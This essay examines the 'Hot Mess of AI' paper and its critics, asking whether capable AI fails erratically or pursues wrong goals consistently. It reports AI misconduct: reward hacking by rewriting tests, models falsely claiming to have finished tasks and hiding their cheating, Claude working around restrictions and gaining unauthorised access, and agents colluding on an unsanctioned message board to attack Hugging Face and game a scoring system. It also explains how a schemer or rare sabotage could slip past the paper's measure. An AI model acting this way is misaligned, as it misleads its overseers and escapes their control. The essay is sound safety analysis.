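The opposite can also happen if an agent stops making erratic errors but keeps making consistent ones. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Claude was more accurate than Llama, and 61 per cent of its errors were consistent, compared with 25 per cent of Llama's. The study counted a question as consistent if the model took at most two different routes over ten runs, so these figures don't measure the same thing as the ratio in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Strict marking also inflated the number of consistent errors.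 On hard questions, about 30 per cent of them were right answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul".

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

The hot mess theory was originally about coherence in the ordinary sense, not about the mix of errors. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to that ordinary sense. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model which outcome it preferred. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

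More capable models had clearer preferences and contradicted themselves less. The researchers looked for cycles, in which a model prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all trios, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1 per cent. A utility function, which gives each outcome a score, also predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. When asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models picked their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

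Some models chose "A" whichever outcome came first, which Mazeika and colleagues treated as indifference. For instance, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000, but consistently chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car. Counting such answers as inconsistent instead would strengthen the trend, because they were rarer in larger models.

These results are more direct evidence against the hot mess theory than the size experiments are for it. The 2023 survey asked how well a single utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, and such a function better explains the stated preferences of more capable models. But a model can answer one-line questions consistently and still lose track of its goal over a long task. The study also can't show whether errors become more or less erratic, because there is no correct ranking of the 500 outcomes to check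 the answers against. If a model's preferences are wrong, making them more consistent would turn variance into bias.

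## Does this make the pursuit of a wrong goal less likely?

Hägele and colleagues argue that it does. As AI improves, people will give it longer tasks. Failures get more erratic as models reason and act for longer, and making the models larger doesn't reliably undo this. So they expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents and less like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have.

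"The Hot Mess of AI" predicts in its abstract that AIs will be "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal", but its experiments support a claim about the mix of consistent and erratic failures. In the team's tests, bias also grew with length, but more slowly than variance. Suppose a model's error is 0.2 on short tasks, with an error-incoherence of 0.4, and 0.6 on long tasks, with an error-incoherence of 0.6. The consistent part of the error doubles from 0.12 to 0.24, even though its share falls from 60 to 40 per cent.

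### Why the authors expect erratic failure

Besides the build-up of uncorrected noise over long runs, Hägele and colleagues give another reason to expect the trend to continue. A *dynamical system* is anything whose next state follows from its present one by some rule. A language model is one, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. *Optimisers* are a much narrower class of dynamical system, whose steps reliably bring them closer to some goal. Training has to turn the model into an optimiser and also give it the right goal, and it is unclear which of the two will prove more robust.

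The paper describes the optimisers of any fixed goal as a set of "measure zero" among dynamical systems. Similarly, a line has no area, so a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on it. Larger models can also do more, so they have more ways to stray. In their blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

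Sohl-Dickstein, replying to critics, defended extrapolating from small experiments to superintelligence. Progress in AI rests on scaling laws, regular relationships between a model's size and its loss, and these have often held from toy systems to very capable models. He expects measurements of this kind to predict how superintelligent systems behave better than thought experiments do. That principle is reasonable, but loss falls smoothly and consistently with size, whereas error-incoherence rises with size in some experiments and falls in others, so there isn't yet a law for error-incoherence to extrapolate.

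### Goals that developers train by mistake

The authors make one large exception to their forecast. They split bias into two parts:

$$\text{Bias}=\text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

Bias<sub>mesa</sub> is how far the model's average behaviour departs from its training objective. (The name comes from "mesa-optimiser", a trained model that is itself an optimiser.) Bias<sub>spec</sub> is how far the training objective departs from what the developers intended.

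A company that wants working software might reward a coding agent for passing tests. If the agent learns to rewrite the tests so that they always pass, this reward hacking is part of Bias<sub>spec</sub>, because the agent is doing what the training rewarded. If the agent reliably copies itself to other machines, which neither helps it pass tests nor serves the company, that behavior is part of Bias<sub>mesa</sub>.

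A more capable model gets better at its training objective, so its variance and Bias<sub>mesa</sub> should shrink, but Bias<sub>spec</sub> need not. Suppose the variance is 0.2 and each part of the bias is 0.1. The squared bias is then 0.04 and error-incoherence is 0.83. If the variance and Bias<sub>mesa</sub> fall to a hundredth of their size, the squared bias is still about 0.01, but the variance is only 0.002, and error-incoherence falls to 0.16. So when the objective is badly chosen, better models fail more consistently.

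Hägele and colleagues say they worry about misspecified goals, though they believe their own tasks had no meaningful misspecification. This worry explains why they recommend more research on reward hacking, which is a consistent failure, even though they forecast erratic ones. They have become relatively less worried about goals that arise unbidden and relatively more worried about goals that developers reward by accident. How well their forecast holds depends on how often developers make that mistake, which is easier to make when a task has no answer key. Exam questions have one, but much of the work people want from AI does not.

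### Small errors and large powers

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM asked why anyone should be reassured by a high ratio in a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in. If such a model pursued a goal outside its training, the goal would vary between copies and over time.

But the example is reassuring because its bias is tiny. A model with a variance of 0.5 and a squared bias of 0.05 also has an error-incoherence above 0.9, yet it makes far more errors that are consistent. The claim about time also goes beyond what the team measured, because error-incoherence compares separate runs. A model could settle on a different wrong goal at the start of each run and pursue it steadily for weeks, and its errors would still count largely as variance. One author accepted in the discussion that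 consistency within a single run is a separate property, which the paper did not study.

In 2023, the pseudonymous writer gwern raised a more basic objection by retelling Sohl-Dickstein's essay from the point of view of an amoeba. By the essay's logic, amoebas should have little to fear from humans, who are much less coherent than they are, yet people routinely kill amoebas with soap and bleach, mostly without noticing. To take comfort from incoherence, gwern argued, one would have to show that it grows fast enough to offset the growth in power, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

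Another commenter on the essay suggested replacing "intelligence" in the classic arguments with intelligence multiplied by coherence. Developers train for that combination, and a model too incoherent to take over the world would also struggle to compete in the market. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* adds that people will give more capable models wider access and check their work less, so the same fault can do more damage.

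The original blog post for "The Hot Mess of AI" said outright that erratic AI isn't safe and that industrial accidents can cause serious harm. Still, erratic failure differs in an important way from consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Errors that point in different directions don't form a plan, and an AI that loses track of running a power plant probably won't resist when someone replaces it.

But the amoeba story raises a problem for the forecast itself, because a creature with muddled goals can still be consistent about the one thing that harms someone else. People may be a hot mess in general, but they regularly disinfect their kitchens, which harms any amoebas living there.

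### Would the tests catch a schemer?

A schemer is a model that behaves well while people are watching so that it can pursue a different goal later. RobertM complained that the paper "basically assumes away" such models, which would look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring them. Sohl-Dickstein answered that scheming fits cleanly into the framework as bias, because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome its developers don't want.

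This answers a question about definitions, but the experiments could hardly have detected a schemer. A schemer would have no obvious reason to fail a chemistry question on purpose, so its errors on GPQA would be much like an honest model's. The safety questions ask outright whether the model would accept being disconnected, and a schemer would choose the safe answer. The harm would come later, in situations the tests did not include. In the current version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the method can show little about hidden objectives.

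Even the definition works less well for a cautious schemer. Suppose a model sabotages its task in one run out of a hundred, when a good opportunity happens to arise, and always in the same way and for the same purpose. Because it has only one way to fail, its ratio equals its success rate, 0.99, so the measure would class this deliberate sabotage as almost purely erratic.

### Good reasons to be unpredictable

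A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that the measure in *The Hot Mess of AI* would count a rock-paper-scissors player who chose moves at random as heavily incoherent, however well it played. Picking each move at random with equal odds, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, is the safest way to play against a strong opponent, because the opponent can exploit any pattern.

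The measured variance depends on the scoring. If an experimenter marks rock as the only right answer, the rock-paper-scissors player gets a Brier ratio of 0.5. If the experimenter scores only whether a program passes its tests, two different programs that both pass have no variance. The paper's main tests had fixed right answers, so the objection doesn't affect those results. It matters more for bargaining, security and other contests, where an AI with a fixed goal would have good reason to vary its methods.

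### Is "measure zero" an argument?

RobertM called the measure-zero argument vacuous and quoted a rebuttal by the model Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero among all dynamical systems. Language models can do both because developers train them rather than picking systems at random, and developers now put great effort into training models that can solve hard problems over long periods.

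Sohl-Dickstein agreed with the rebuttal and said it was his own point, that almost every useful property takes hard work. He argued that the companies direct this work at reducing total error and put no meaningful pressure on how much of the remaining error is bias and how much is variance.

If every useful property takes work, however, the argument gives no particular reason to expect erratic failures, because pursuing the right goal has measure zero too. Development also seems likely to change how errors divide between bias and variance. Developers can reduce variance without knowing the right answer, for instance by taking a vote among several attempts, but they usually have to notice a bias before they can remove it, so the consistent errors that graders miss may well last longest.

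### How a capable system with a wrong goal should fail

David Johnston defended the paper in the comments on RobertM's critique, and made a better case for its relevance than the paper does. He started from an idea associated with the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that capabilities generalise further than alignment. On this view, training at some point produces a general ability to get things done, but leaves rather open what the system will try to do.

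A capable system pursuing a wrong goal should fail consistently. It can find the best way to reach its goal, so it should usually act the same way each time. Johnston's example was an agent in a simple video game that had learned to move to the right instead of pursuing a coin. If very capable models fail erratically instead, that is evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

Johnston also considered a system that picks a new wrong goal at random. He thought it would be unstable, because if it lost track of yesterday's state, it might pick another goal today and end up acting erratically. That seems right for a system that doesn't retain its state, but an agent that keeps notes on its plans could stick to the first goal it picked.

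He said he didn't know how strong the evidence was, only which way it pointed. To illustrate weak evidence, suppose someone thinks a future system has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous wrong goal, and that erratic test failures have a 40 per cent chance of appearing if it does and a 60 per cent chance if it doesn't. Seeing erratic failures should then lower their estimate from 10 to about 7 per cent. For a schemer that performs normally under test, the two chances are about equal, so the estimate hardly changes. RobertM was unimpressed because he already thought that a misaligned superintelligence would probably be a schemer.

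### What the authors changed

The critics got some of what they wanted, including the new name, error-incoherence. One author agreed that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had studied, and conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said they had written much more hastily than the paper, although more people would probably read it.

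RobertM's critique quotes the original list of implications, so it is possible to compare it with the current one:

| Original blog post | Current blog post |
|---|---|
| "Our results are evidence" | "Our results are a piece of evidence" |
| "Variance dominates on complex tasks" | "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks" |
| "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
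| "This shifts alignment priorities" | "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking" |
| "Unpredictability is still dangerous" | "Limitations of our framework" |

Most of the new wording stays closer to the measurements. For example, "supercoherence" was a claim about a system's behaviour as a whole, while its replacement is about errors. The last change helps by admitting limits, but it removes the warning that incoherent AI isn't safe. The power plant, the French poetry, the comparison with industrial accidents and the argument about dynamical systems all remain.

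### The failures of 2026

The people who investigated AI failures in 2026 weren't testing the paper's forecast, so any comparison has to rely on their descriptions of what went wrong.

In April, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described one researcher's experience of giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long tasks that were hard to check. The models often stopped early and said they had finished, played down problems, and cheated without making that clear. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. To the researcher, the models seemed to seek the *appearance* of success, driven by "a kludge of motivations that perform well in training". The researcher did not attribute the behavior to coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage, and thought the main cause was probably poor grading of hard-to-check work.

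The motives behind these failures may be muddled, but they push in a consistent direction, so the failures match neither the paperclip maximiser nor the French poetry example. The suspected cause is misspecified training, which Hägele and colleagues made an exception for in their forecast. The account therefore doesn't refute them, but it suggests that the exception may cover a large share of the failures people will care about, since many important tasks are hard to check. The evidence is mostly one researcher's experience with unusually demanding tasks, and that researcher gave a 70 per cent chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks. In the same essay, the researcher warns that models could learn to seek apparent success over longer periods and by broader means, which could eventually lead to a takeover.

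Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, among other cases, Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Working around a restriction looks more like overstepping a limit to finish a task than like losing track of the task. But the same type of act can occur on many different tasks without occurring on every run of any one of them.

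Earlier in the autumn, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covered four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. Of the cases discussed here, these most resemble industrial accidents, but they may not have involved any erratic behaviour. If Claude carried on with the exercise as described, a rerun under the same conditions could well have ended the same way.

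Other cases better fit the older worry that an AI will pursue a wrong goal. In case studies of what it calls agentic misalignment, Anthropic describes models that act on their own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. These cases show that models can do this, but not how consistently they do it.

The largest incident of the year involved many agents acting together. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a security test that included many impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked,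 so that they could get it to accept their cheating. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The agents divided up the work over several days, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which is nothing like drifting off into poetry. They were trying to get a passing score, which is much closer to reward hacking than to pursuing a goal unrelated to their training. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it doesn't show which part of the bias was responsible.

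The 700 agents also do not count as 700 independent pieces of evidence, because about 95 per cent of those involved were copies of one model and they were reading one another's messages. Averaging works only when errors are independent. A vote among the agents on the board would have favoured the attack.

The incident also shows how much error-incoherence depends on what counts as a repeat of the same task. To simplify, if OpenAI had given 20,000 agents the same task and joining the attack was the only way to fail, the 700 that joined would have failed and the other 96.5 per cent would have succeeded. Error-incoherence would then be 0.965, and the failure would look almost entirely erratic. But Wijk and colleagues found that of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. For those agents alone, error-incoherence would be below 0.1, and the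 same behaviour would look almost entirely consistent.
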